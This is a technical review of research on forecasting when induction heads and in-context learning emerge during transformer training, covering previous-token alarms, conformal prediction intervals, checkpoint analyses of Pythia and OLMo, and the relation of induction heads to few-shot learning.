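Howe trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language and set an alarm to trigger when the previous-token score reached 0.10. The alarm and the best loss rule both had a rank correlation of 0.977 with onset, but the alarm triggered a median of 975 steps before onset, or about 15% of the time to onset, compared with 50 steps for the loss rule.

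Howe also tried a graded measure of copying, which registers partial improvement before a model can copy reliably. Early in training, its rank correlation with onset was −0.03, so it did not predict which runs would have an early onset. Measurements of the attention heads ranked the runs better.

It's possible to estimate roughly how much the alarm narrows down the date. If the 30 onsets follow a bell curve, their range of 1,750 steps (from 5,650 to 7,400) implies a standard deviation of about 430. If the ordinary correlation is as high as the rank correlation, a line fitted to the alarm times would leave a typical error of

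430 × √(1 − 0.977²) ≈ 90 steps

That would be a large improvement on guessing the average every time. However, the seeds barely differed enough for the test, with a spread only 0.01 above the minimum Howe had set in advance.

The conformal intervals contained the onset in all 15 of the runs held out for testing, but any signal would have had a one-half probability of the same result. With the other 15 runs used for calibration, k for 90% coverage is 14.4, which rounds up to 15. The largest calibration error therefore sets the interval width, and all 15 held-out runs fall inside the interval whenever the largest of the 30 errors is in the calibration half.

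*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of this coverage. With 15 calibration runs and a 90% target, the long-run coverage has about a one-in-five chance of being below 90%. It would take 128 calibration runs to be 95% sure that the long-run coverage is within five percentage points of 90%.

Howe then froze the rule and tested it on two configurations that had not been used to choose it. The prediction intervals contained the onset in all 10 runs of one configuration and in 9 of 10 runs of the other. Conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage when the configuration changes, so these results are evidence that the relation between alarm and onset carried over to the new configurations.

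### A language built to defeat the alarm

Previous-token attention gives warning of induction only if the network has no other reason to develop it. Howe set out to supply another reason.

In a language where the next token depends only on the current one, looking one place back doesn't help unless the model can use the result for copying. Howe found no such trap in languages of this type. A trap requires a language where the next token depends on both the current token and the one before it. For example, B might usually be followed by C when A came before it, but by E when D came before it. A model at B must then know the preceding token to predict well, whether or not anything in the text repeats. Finding a suitable language took some adjustment, because the model gained nothing by looking back when the pairs were too hard to learn, and induction did not develop within the training budget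 when the language was too rich.

Howe then trained ten models on the trap language while preventing them from forming induction. The previous-token alarm went off in all ten.

This result matters more for real language models than the successes do, because in ordinary text the last two words often predict the next one better than the last word alone. A model predicting what follows "States" does better if it knows the preceding word was "United". The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed was learning common three- and four-token sequences thousands of steps before its induction heads formed. Forecasting from previous-token attention alone could easily produce a false alarm in a one-layer model trained on English, which will never form induction heads.

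Howe reports that the previous-token score and a graded behavioural signal each give false alarms in some setting when used alone. Howe's remedy is a combined alarm that requires both signals at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in either language, and it ranked the onsets perfectly in the trap language. The signals might correct each other because attention that serves only to read pairs produces no copying, while favouring any token that has already appeared can slightly improve performance on repeated text without a previous-token head.

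Combining the two signals loses some lead time, since the alarm can't go off until the slower one has arrived. As the loss rule showed, a perfect ranking doesn't measure how much lead time is left. Howe's later tally of 80 runs, which covers both languages, provides some evidence of how much remains. The latest alarm came at 90% of the time to onset, so even that run had some warning.

Howe presents the combined alarm as a fix prompted by the trap experiment, so a different kind of trap would test it more severely. The only traps Howe tried were languages built on pairs.

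### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The rule so far adds a fixed number of steps to the alarm time. Howe next changed the training settings to find out what determines that delay. Halving the learning rate lengthened it 2.27-fold, and halving the batch size lengthened it 2.35-fold. A delay fixed in steps would not have changed in either case, and a delay fixed in tokens would have doubled with the smaller batch but stayed the same with the lower learning rate. Howe's preregistered test therefore found no single measure of training time in which the delay is constant. The fixed number of steps had held in the two earlier configurations because those changes happened to leave the overall pace of learning about the same.

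Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm nearly always came at a similar fraction of the time to onset. The median fraction was 0.843, the middle half of the runs lay between 0.825 and 0.865, and the extremes were 0.739 and 0.898. Inverting the median gives the replacement rule:

onset ≈ 1.19 × alarm time

One would expect a proportion of this kind if changing the settings speeds up or slows down every stage of training by the same factor, as changing the learning rate does exactly in the product model.

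Howe found the proportion in hindsight, then tested it on five new models trained at a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used. Before the test, Howe fixed the predicted interval for onset at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. These limits closely match the extremes of the 80 runs, where the alarm came at 0.898 and 0.739 of the onset time (1/0.898 is 1.11 and 1/0.739 is 1.35). All five onsets fell inside the interval, and the alarm did not go off in new runs that couldn't form the circuit.

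All five onsets fell within the interval, but this is weak evidence because the interval is so wide. If the new runs had come from the same distribution as the old ones, all five would have fallen between the old extremes about 89% of the time. The individual results are more persuasive. Onset came at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm time, so a forecast of 1.19 times the alarm time would have been within about 3% in every run.

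The stability of the fraction makes the rule look slightly better than it is. When the alarm goes off, a forecaster needs to know how much longer to wait, and the remaining wait ranged from 10% to 26% of the time to onset. That is between 11% and 36% of the time already elapsed, more than a threefold range.

### Is the forecast narrower than a guess?

Suppose that a run in Howe's original configuration raises its alarm at step 5,550, which is 975 steps before the middle of the observed range of onsets. The proportional rule then gives these dates:

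- Earliest: 1.11 × 5,550 ≈ 6,160
- Central: 1.19 × 5,550 ≈ 6,600
- Latest: 1.36 × 5,550 ≈ 7,550

The proportional interval is about 1,400 steps wide. The range of onsets across the 30 earlier seeds is 1,750 steps wide and, if new seeds behave like the old ones, would contain a new seed's onset about 94% of the time. In this configuration, the proportional interval is only a fifth narrower than that range, which requires no measurements of the new run.

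The comparison is a little unfair because the proportional interval has to work across many configurations. The rough estimate above suggests that an interval fitted to this configuration alone could be much tighter. Even so, if the earliest and latest runs both had the median lead, their proportional intervals would not overlap, since the earliest run's would end near step 6,360 and the latest run's would begin near step 7,130.

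The alarm is most useful in a configuration that nobody has trained before, where the alternative is a formula based on the settings. In the worst of the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues trained with several seeds, onset came 51% later than their formula predicts, whereas onset in Howe's five runs at a new learning rate came within 3% of the alarm's central forecast. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the two methods were tested on different models and text. The formula also gives a forecast before training starts, whereas the alarm comes after most of the time to onset has passed. It makes sense to use the formula to decide when to begin measuring closely, then switch to the alarm.

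### How much the small samples can support

All these tests are small, so for each one the table lists a worse underlying rate that could still have produced the result, and the probability of getting that result at that rate.

| Test | Result | Worse rate that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same configuration | 15 of 15 covered | 80% coverage would do this 3.5% of the time |
| First unseen configuration | 10 of 10 covered | 70% coverage, 2.8% |
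| Second unseen configuration | 9 of 10 covered | 60% coverage would do this or better 4.6% of the time |
| Unseen learning rate, proportional rule | 5 of 5 covered | 50% coverage, 3.1% |
| Runs that can't form the circuit | No false alarms in 33 | A 9% false-alarm rate, 4.5% |

These calculations treat the runs in each test as independent, which is slightly optimistic. The same calibration runs set the interval width for every held-out run, so an unrepresentative calibration set would affect them all.

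Ten runs are thus enough to distinguish a good interval from a bad one, but not 90% coverage from 75%. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because Howe would have needed 59 runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that it is below 5%. The figure of 33 also relies on using a suitable alarm for each language, and leaves out the ten false alarms from previous-token attention alone. A forecaster with a new dataset has to decide in advance which alarm to use, and the combined one is the safer choice.

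### Why five-sixths of the way?

Howe has no explanation for the fraction of 0.84, but tentatively hypothesizes that other learnable patterns in the data compete with induction for the same weight updates. In the trial versions of the trap language, such patterns delayed onset and lengthened the wait after the alarm in proportion.

The exact fraction, 0.84, depends on the thresholds for the alarm and for onset, but we need to explain why it stays roughly constant when onset times vary threefold. The late arrival fits the solvable attention models, in which previous-token attention is the last part of the circuit to grow.

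Without an explanation for the proportional rule, it is hard to say when it should fail. It is likely to fail when settings change partway through a run, because it counts every step since the start equally. Howe compared runs that had different settings, but none whose settings changed partway. Suppose the learning rate is halved just after an alarm at step 5,550, and the remaining 975 steps before onset stretch by the same factor of 2.27 as in Howe's comparison. Onset would come at about step 7,760, after the end of the interval. Most large training runs lower the learning rate gradually, which would have a similar but smaller effect.

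A proportional lead is also short when onset comes early. In the public Pythia models, induction appears between steps 512 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step run. If the same fraction applied, the lead would be about 80 to 160 steps, or roughly 0.1% of the run. Anyone who wanted to pause such a run and investigate would have to measure attention every few dozen steps from the beginning.

### Could an alarm go off earlier?

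The lead might be much longer if the future previous-token head could be recognised before it started attending to the preceding token. In finished models, previous-token heads have a distinctive pattern in the spectrum of their weights. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) preregistered the question of whether this pattern would identify the head early, and tracked it through 22 public checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The pattern did not identify the head early. It appeared together with the behaviour, between about 1 and 4 billion tokens, and the future head even scored low on it partway through formation.

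Xu (2026) reports a more hopeful result from three public models that each use about a billion weights per token, though one has about 7 billion in total. A different spectral measure, which estimates how many directions a head is using, rose one or two checkpoints before the induction heads appeared. But Xu found this lead in hindsight, using ten widely spaced checkpoints from a single run of each model. Xu therefore couldn't test whether an earlier rise goes with an earlier onset, and had no runs without induction to check for false alarms. The finding is worth testing in the way Howe did.

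Coordination between the layers may be a better candidate for forecasting onset. In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, it began to grow at about step 2,000, well before previous-token attention became strong. Nobody appears to have set a warning threshold for it and measured how accurately that threshold forecasts onset.

### What Howe leaves open

Howe acknowledges that the work covers only one ability, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages, and that each blind test changed only one or two settings. Howe also probed public checkpoints of larger models, but the gaps between checkpoints limit how precisely onset can be dated. All the training ran on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold at larger scales, but others could repeat the experiment cheaply.

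Howe lists further obstacles to using the method on the largest models. Researchers know which part of the induction circuit to watch, but nobody has identified an equivalent for most of the abilities that worry people. Developers also train each large model only once, so they have no set of seeds to calibrate on and no matching runs in which the ability can't form. Howe considers a library of such blocked runs the most practical thing a developer could build, but it would be expensive at full size, and calibrating on smaller models would raise the exchangeability problem again. Any change to the training recipe that alters the pace of learning also requires a new calibration. Nghiem and colleagues had the same problem with their misalignment monitor. When they switched from adjusting a small set of added weights to adjusting the whole model, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, but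 at the old threshold it missed about 22% of the dangerous ones instead of 1.8%.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of Howe's results or published reply to them. A replication could use *PolyPythias* (2025), which provides 45 additional Pythia runs, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, and about 7,000 checkpoints. With the original run, each size has ten seeds, which is enough to check whether runs with an early alarm also tend to have an early onset. One run per size can't show this.

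Some of the seeds may never develop an induction circuit. Baherwani and colleagues tested ten runs at each of these sizes on continuing a repeated string of numbers. All ten runs learned to do it at both 160 and 410 million weights, though at widely varying steps, but some of the smaller models never did. A model can fail on one prompt and still have an induction circuit, so a replicator would need to test those runs on repeated random tokens before counting them as negatives. The public checkpoints are also too far apart to measure a lead of 100 steps, so a replicator would have to retrain the small models and save them more often, as Lee and colleagues did with the 14-million-weight version.

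## Do the signals come first in the checkpoints of real language models?

Howe's forecasts worked on two-layer transformers trained on artificial languages. Howe examined seven sets of public checkpoints from larger models trained on ordinary text, and previous-token attention also came before copying in all of them. But the checkpoints are too far apart to measure how much earlier it came, and there are too few comparable runs to test a forecast.

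### Which models have early enough checkpoints?

To check whether the signals come before induction, researchers need weights saved just before and just after induction appears, and few developers release them. Pythia has the best early coverage, with checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and further doublings up to 512, then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. Checkpoints for the OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), start much later, as do those for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model.

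| Model | Tokens per step | Early checkpoints used in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.1 million | 0.54, 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo, first version | About 4 million | 8 and 12 billion |
| OLMo 1B, July 2024 version | About 2 million | 2, 10 and 23 billion |
| OLMo-2 1B | 2.1 million | 1 and 21 billion |
| OLMoE | About 4 million | 20 and 41 billion |

Checkpoints can only put bounds on a lead. Suppose the alarm falls between checkpoints a₀ and a₁, and onset falls between b₀ and b₁. Then

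b₀ − a₁ ≤ lead ≤ b₁ − a₀

If a Pythia model first passes the alarm threshold at the step-512 checkpoint and first copies at the step-1,000 checkpoint, the alarm came between steps 256 and 512 and onset came between steps 512 and 1,000. The alarm could therefore have preceded onset by anywhere from almost no steps to 744. In OLMoE, induction heads are already present at the first public checkpoint, so we can't tell from the public checkpoints whether the alarm came before onset.

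### Seven sets of checkpoints

Howe probed five sets of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and one set each from OLMo and OLMo-2. For each set, the table gives the last checkpoint before copying passed 2 nats and the highest previous-token score of any early-layer head at that checkpoint.

| Model | Tokens | Previous-token score | Copy advantage (nats) | Copying above 2 nats by |
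|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.022 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

At 1.07 billion tokens, Pythia's previous-token score was already about ten times its starting level, but its prefix-matching score had not yet jumped from 0.019 to 0.93. At the next checkpoint, the copy advantage was 9.7 nats.

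The Pythia and OLMo-2 results don't depend much on the onset threshold, because copying had hardly begun in either. OLMo's result does, because its copy advantage was already 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, both the alarm and onset would have come by that checkpoint, and it might no longer be possible to tell which came first.

Howe fixed the thresholds for the two OLMo families before looking at them, and the predictions held in both. The earlier Pythia prediction had failed because previous-token attention led by more than Howe expected and the training loss also gave a real warning, one checkpoint ahead. The previous-token alarm still came before the best loss alarm in four of the five Pythia sets. Howe reports leads of one to eight checkpoints, but the larger leads are hard to interpret because Pythia's early checkpoints are so close together. The eighth checkpoint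 before step 1,000 is at step 4, when a network has barely started to learn.

The signals came first in all seven sets of checkpoints. If the order in each set were a coin toss, the chance of that result would be 1 in 128. But the five Pythia models share a design and very similar training data, so they are closer to one observation than five. Counting each model family once raises the chance to 1 in 8.

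The same order could appear even if the signal were useless for forecasting, because previous-token attention is useful on its own in ordinary text, as it is in Howe's trap language. None of the seven sets includes a model that can't form the induction circuit, so the false-alarm rate on real text is unknown.

Previous-token heads seem to be part of the mechanism in models of this size. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a methods paper by Yongzhong Xu, tested this by removing eight or nine of them from finished models. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on an artificial induction test fell from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads did no harm. The same happened in OLMo 1B, though its accuracy started at only 1%. The OLMoE result is weak because removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while removing random heads lowered it by 3.5 points.

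### Why one run per configuration isn't enough

Testing whether a signal forecasts differences in onset between seeds requires several runs of one configuration whose onsets visibly differ. All five Pythia sets jump between the same two checkpoints, so they show no difference in onset for an alarm to predict. Comparing Pythia with OLMo doesn't help, because the data, batch size and architecture differ too.

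Cost is the main reason for the shortage of seeds. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, so its developers trained one copy of each model instead. *PolyPythias* later supplied more seeds for the smaller sizes but kept the original checkpoint schedule. If all ten runs of a given size start copying between steps 512 and 1,000, the checkpoints will again show the same onset for all of them.

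Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured previous-token attention in these extra runs, with nine seeds at each of four model sizes. On English stories, the strongest previous-token head in a model typically emerged around step 1,000. In larger models, previous-token attention started rising earlier and rose more steeply. A single curve fitted to all the models placed the start of the rise between steps 512 and 2,000. It explained 95% of the variation in the scores, although much of that variation is the difference between untrained and trained networks. Trott did not measure induction, so the study doesn't show whether the seeds that were slightly ahead on previous-token attention were also ahead on copying.

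### Does a head's output change before its attention does?

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu looks for an earlier signal in Pythia 1B, the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B, and OLMoE. Xu counts 30 checkpoints, ten per model, but writes in the limitations section that only eight were used for OLMoE.

The signal is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a head's output occupies. Xu gave each model 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Every sequence contained a random pair A B somewhere among other tokens and ended with a second A. Stacking a head's 2,000 outputs at that second A gives a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Then

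pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This is the formula for effective rank, applied to one head's outputs instead of a model's hidden states. With 90% in one direction and 10% in another, the ratio is about 1.4.

Xu compared this with induction selectivity, which is the head's attention to the correct position (the B after the first A) divided by its average attention to other positions. A head counts as an induction head if this ratio is 50 or more. The main example is head 4 in layer 4 of Pythia 1B (L4·H4), the most selective induction head in the finished model.

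| Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The ratio had risen tenfold by 0.54 billion tokens, when the head was still paying less attention to the correct position than to an average one. Plausibly, the head had stopped averaging over the whole context and begun passing on particular tokens, which makes its output vary more from one sequence to the next. That would fit the solvable models, in which the output side develops before the match. But this change would not yet show that the head would later attend to matches.

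Xu describes the lead as about 12-fold (6.29 billion tokens divided by 0.54 billion is 11.7). But the series omits the public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so it has no measurements between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens. Another of the paper's tables includes step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, where the highest induction selectivity of any head is already 125. The table doesn't show which head this is, but at least one induction head had clearly formed by then. If that head was L4·H4, the ratio falls to 3.9. In steps, the participation ratio rose between 64 and 256, and selectivity passed 50 between 512 and 1,000. The lead would then be 256 to 936 steps, which is still longer than Howe's rule implies for the previous-token alarm in Pythia.

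The participation ratio also fell by half, from 27.4 to 13.2, just before the head formed, so an alarm that required a sustained rise would have reset.

### Would anyone have known which head to watch?

In all ten induction heads that Xu examined, the participation ratio was elevated at or before the checkpoint where the head became selective. Xu chose these heads because they were induction heads in the finished model. To use the signal during training, an observer would also need to know how often the ratio rises in heads that never become induction heads.

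Some evidence suggests that this is common. In the heads that Xu plotted as examples, the ratio rose two to four checkpoints before a head became an attention sink, which puts most of its attention on the first token regardless of the text. The fully trained Pythia 1B has about 74 sinks among its 128 heads and only three heads in its induction circuit. Based on these counts, a head whose ratio rises is more likely to become a sink than to join the induction circuit. Xu acknowledges that the ratio indicates specialisation in general, and that ranking heads by it puts sinks and general-purpose early-layer heads ahead of induction heads.

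In the previous-token heads, however, the participation ratio changed at the same checkpoint as the attention pattern, so on this grid of checkpoints the measure doesn't help predict when these heads will form.

Attention sinks complicate any general measure of attention because they form on a different schedule from induction heads. In OLMo 1B, three induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but the share of heads acting as sinks was only 7% at 117 billion tokens and rose to 70% by 264 billion. A measure of how concentrated attention is across the whole model would therefore change sharply long after the induction heads had formed.

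### Thirty heads or one?

By Xu's milestones, OLMo 1B reaches induction at 23 billion tokens and previous-token attention at 117 billion. This order seems to contradict Howe's, but the previous-token milestone requires many more heads. It needs thirty with a selectivity of at least 30, while the induction milestone needs only three with a selectivity of at least 50. Thirty heads are 12% of the heads in OLMo 1B and 23% of those in Pythia 1B.

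Thirty heads is far more than the circuit uses, since removing nine ended the little induction the test could detect in OLMo 1B. The 117-billion-token figure measures how widely the pattern had spread, but an alarm needs only the first such head, which could have formed long before the thirtieth, as Howe's scores for the older OLMo suggest. The two versions of OLMo have different training settings, so their dates can't be compared directly, but there is no real conflict over which kind of head comes first.

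### The heads that form first often aren't the ones that last

Xu also screened every head at each checkpoint instead of tracing the final induction heads backwards. Of the heads that appeared in either the first induction circuit or the final one, only about a third appeared in both (0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE).

In OLMo 1B, the early induction heads persisted and more formed later. OLMoE and Pythia 1B both lost strong induction heads. Two of OLMoE's early heads had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. In Pythia 1B, three early heads later stopped acting as induction heads. Removing them would have lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points when they formed, but would have had no effect at the end of training, when all three had become sinks.

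A head can also matter after it stops counting as an induction head. OLMoE's head L6·H1, for example, came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, which is the first step of the alternative route to induction that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2. Removing it from the finished model still caused a 3.1-point drop.

This weakens the evidence for the participation ratio. At least three of the ten heads in Xu's comparison became induction heads well after the model had acquired others. The selectivity of OLMo's L12·H8, for instance, rose from 1 to 56. A rise in the participation ratio of such a head may come before that head's own change of role, but it can't have forecast the model's first induction. The relevant heads for forecasting onset are the ones that formed first, including those that later disappeared.

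Howe's scores avoid the problem by taking the highest value among the eligible heads at each checkpoint, whichever head it belongs to. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, the highest prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, so a model can lose much of the ability itself after a forecast has correctly predicted its onset.

### OLMo acquires copying later than its settings predict

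Aoyama and colleagues did not use OLMo to fit the formula that predicts onset from batch size and context length, so OLMo can be used to test it. They left OLMo out because its first public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, seemed likely to come after induction heads had formed. But Howe's probe shows that copying was still weak at 8 billion tokens.

The first version of OLMo processed about 4 million tokens per update. With a context of 2,048 tokens, that is a batch of about 2,048 sequences, and the formula gives

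N = 574,000 × 2,048^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 1.3 billion tokens

or about 300 updates. Splitting the same number of tokens into sequences of 4,096 would lower the prediction only to 1.1 billion. Howe saw copying pass 2 nats between 8 and 12 billion tokens, which is six to nine times as late as the first figure. For Pythia, the formula was early by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of onset. The formula predicts when prefix matching starts to rise, while Howe's threshold marks a later point, when the model copies fairly well. Howe doesn't give OLMo's prefix-matching scores, so the start of the rise can't be dated. Even if it came at 4 billion tokens, the formula's prediction of about 1.3 billion would be too early by a factor of three. The choice of measure doesn't explain the gap either, because a second version of the formula, which Aoyama and colleagues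 fitted to copying accuracy, also gives about 1.3 billion tokens with these settings.

Very large batches are another possible reason. In the GPT-2 runs behind the formula, the number of updates before onset hardly fell once the batch exceeded 128 sequences. If that number stops falling altogether, OLMo should have needed about as many updates as Pythia, between 512 and 1,000. OLMo needed roughly 1,900 to 2,900, so something else must have slowed it.

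The most obvious possible explanation is the learning rate, which the formula leaves out. Large runs usually raise it gradually over the first thousand steps or more, and a long warm-up could delay the circuit's formation considerably. The training text also differs, and one OLMo run is not enough to separate these explanations.

The later OLMo models are less informative. The formula predicts an onset at about 0.7 to 0.8 billion tokens for their settings. OLMo-2 couldn't copy at 1 billion tokens but could at 21 billion, so the prediction was too early by at least 20% and possibly by a factor of 30. For the July 2024 OLMo, Xu's paper gives conflicting token counts. Its table of how quickly the final circuit appeared implies that one of the circuit's heads was already selective at 2 billion tokens, but its discussion of turnover puts the first induction head at about 10 billion.

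### Denser checkpoints

Researchers have begun to fill the gaps between checkpoints by retraining models. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) retrained Pythia-160M because checkpoints 1,000 steps apart were too coarse for the change they wanted to study. They released the retrained model as *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, with a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. About ten of these checkpoints fall in the gap between steps 512 and 1,000.

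Dahiya and Blondin studied a side effect of copying. The model reads a sentence that names one person once and another twice, and should continue with the name mentioned once. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name. At step 2,000, the original 160-million-weight model chose correctly only 32% of the time, worse than guessing between the two names. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to heads that copy the repeated name. A head that suppresses that name develops later, and accuracy then recovers. The loss on ordinary text fell throughout, so it did not reveal that the model had temporarily got worse at this task. The drop in accuracy also appeared in all nine extra 160-million-weight runs from *PolyPythias*. In the retrained model, it was deepest at step 2,850.

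For OLMo-2, Ai2 has released *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a rerun from the same starting weights with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens, up to step 37,000. Ai2 warns that the rerun isn't identical to the original. Its checkpoints would still narrow the range for the onset, which Howe could place only between 1 and 21 billion tokens.

These releases can be used to test Howe's proportional rule on real text. Under the rule, onset comes no later than 1.36 times the step or token count at which the alarm occurs. In Pythia, the previous-token score had passed 0.10 by step 512, so copying should arrive by about step 700. In OLMo-2, the score had passed 0.10 by 1 billion tokens, so copying should arrive by about 1.4 billion and be plainly visible at the rerun's first trained checkpoint. If copying is still absent at that checkpoint, the rule fails for OLMo-2, at least with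 previous-token attention as the only signal. The combined alarm that Howe recommends would need its own test, and the Pythia-160M rerun is better suited to it because it has checkpoints before and after the likely alarm.

Neither release includes many seeds. The most promising source of more may be an older set of ten GPT-2 runs with 124 and 355 million weights. *PolyPythias* lists 600 checkpoints for each run, and Dahiya and Blondin used two of these runs. If enough of the checkpoints come from early in training, a researcher could compare alarm and onset across seeds without training any models.

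There is little evidence from larger models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, with some data up to 12 billion, and found that several kinds of specialised heads appear at similar token counts whatever the model's size. This suggests that small models can help predict when large ones change, but the paper doesn't test whether one signal comes before another. As of December 2026, no one appears to have measured how well the previous-token signal works as a forecast in a model of more than about a billion weights. *PolyPythias* mentions one set of ten Llama-2-7B runs with different seeds, but its 21 checkpoints are spread over 210 billion tokens and aren't public.

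## Does forecasting induction also forecast few-shot learning?

The signals discussed so far forecast when a model will learn to copy. Few-shot learning, the more common meaning of in-context learning, requires a model to work out a task from a few examples in its prompt. A forecast of copying that is accurate to within a few percent could still be of little use for predicting when a model will become capable of few-shot learning.

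### Copying an answer and working out a task

An induction head can continue a repeated sequence by copying. If a prompt contains the random words "lamp river seven" and later "lamp river", the head can copy "seven" as the next word. Copying is not enough for the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because the right continuation, "Cairo", does not appear in it. The model has to infer that the examples pair countries with their capitals, then recall Egypt's capital from its weights.

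Olsson and colleagues thought one mechanism might still explain most of both abilities. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also helped with translation and a simple kind of abstract pattern matching. They had only a few such examples and called the evidence suggestive.

### Heads that carry the task

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's hidden states can make it perform the task even without useful examples in the prompt.

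To score a head, they run the model on many prompts for one task and average the head's output. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and put the average back in:

function-vector score = probability of the correct answer with the average output − probability without it

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads on this score did not overlap with the top 2% on induction. But the two scores are correlated, so removing induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They then tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

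Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy considerably. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. In the smallest model, function-vector heads and induction heads mattered about equally. The in-context learning score of 2022 compares the loss at the 500th and 50th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, this score instead depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models.

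Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in models with up to 3 billion weights. They also tested models that start shallow and grow by duplicating layers, and models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Few-shot performance depended more on induction heads in these models than in ordinary ones, so an induction forecast may be more relevant to few-shot learning in some architectures than in others.

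Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints each.

| Measure | Starts to rise | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score of the top heads | About step 1,000 of 143,000 | Levels off or falls slightly |
| Function-vector score of the top heads | About step 16,000 | Rises gradually to the end |
| Few-shot accuracy | At about the same time as induction | Rises gradually to the end |

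Eight checkpoints give only rough dates, but the gap between 2 billion and 34 billion tokens is too large for their spacing to explain. Kapl and colleagues also saw function-vector heads emerge after induction heads.

The function-vector score would make a poor early warning because few-shot accuracy starts to improve long before the score does. The score also measures a change in the probability of the correct answer, so a head can't score highly until the rest of the model can turn the head's output into that answer.

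Induction might still be a useful early sign if function-vector heads develop from induction heads. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that learning induction may make the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, but that fits poorly with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores. If induction were a necessary step, its onset would at least mark the earliest point at which few-shot learning could begin. Testing whether it is necessary requires interfering with induction during training.

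### Few-shot learning without the jump in copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings for 19,900 steps, but excluded from the loss every token that completed a repeated pair, which was 32% of the tokens. Wang and Murfet's zero-weight runs removed the reward for copying in a similar way, but in a far smaller model.

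They compared the result with an ordinary run, using 34 tasks where the model has to generate the answer instead of picking it out of the question.

| | Ordinary training | Copying not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy on random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose prefix-matching score passed 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy at the end | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same, with the correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

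Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens left copying at 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the loss of copying. When the correct answer did not appear in the examples, few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time in both runs. Function-vector heads also developed without the usual jump in induction.

Anyone using that jump to detect few-shot learning would therefore have missed its onset. The experiment doesn't prove that induction is unnecessary, because copying was only weakened and one strong prefix-matching head remained. The main comparison also uses only one seed, though two further pairs of runs showed similar trends.

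Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the in-context learning score without the tokens that copying could predict. In the ordinary run, the sudden jump disappeared. So the jump, which researchers have used since 2022 to mark the onset of in-context learning, seems to be mainly a change in copying.

Copying can also inflate few-shot accuracy. On three tasks that use whole sentences or questions, including judging sentiment, the ordinary model's average accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when no example in the prompt had the correct answer as its label. This is a harsh test for a task with two labels, since every example then has the label that is wrong for the question being tested. Still, some of the early improvement that Yin and Steinhardt saw could come from copying labels.

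### Several circuits in succession

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a small task that copying cannot solve. Each sequence contains four items with their labels, followed by a query item that is not among them. Three different tasks assign labels to the same 64 classes of items. The network has to identify the task from the four examples and then recall from its weights the label that task gives the query.

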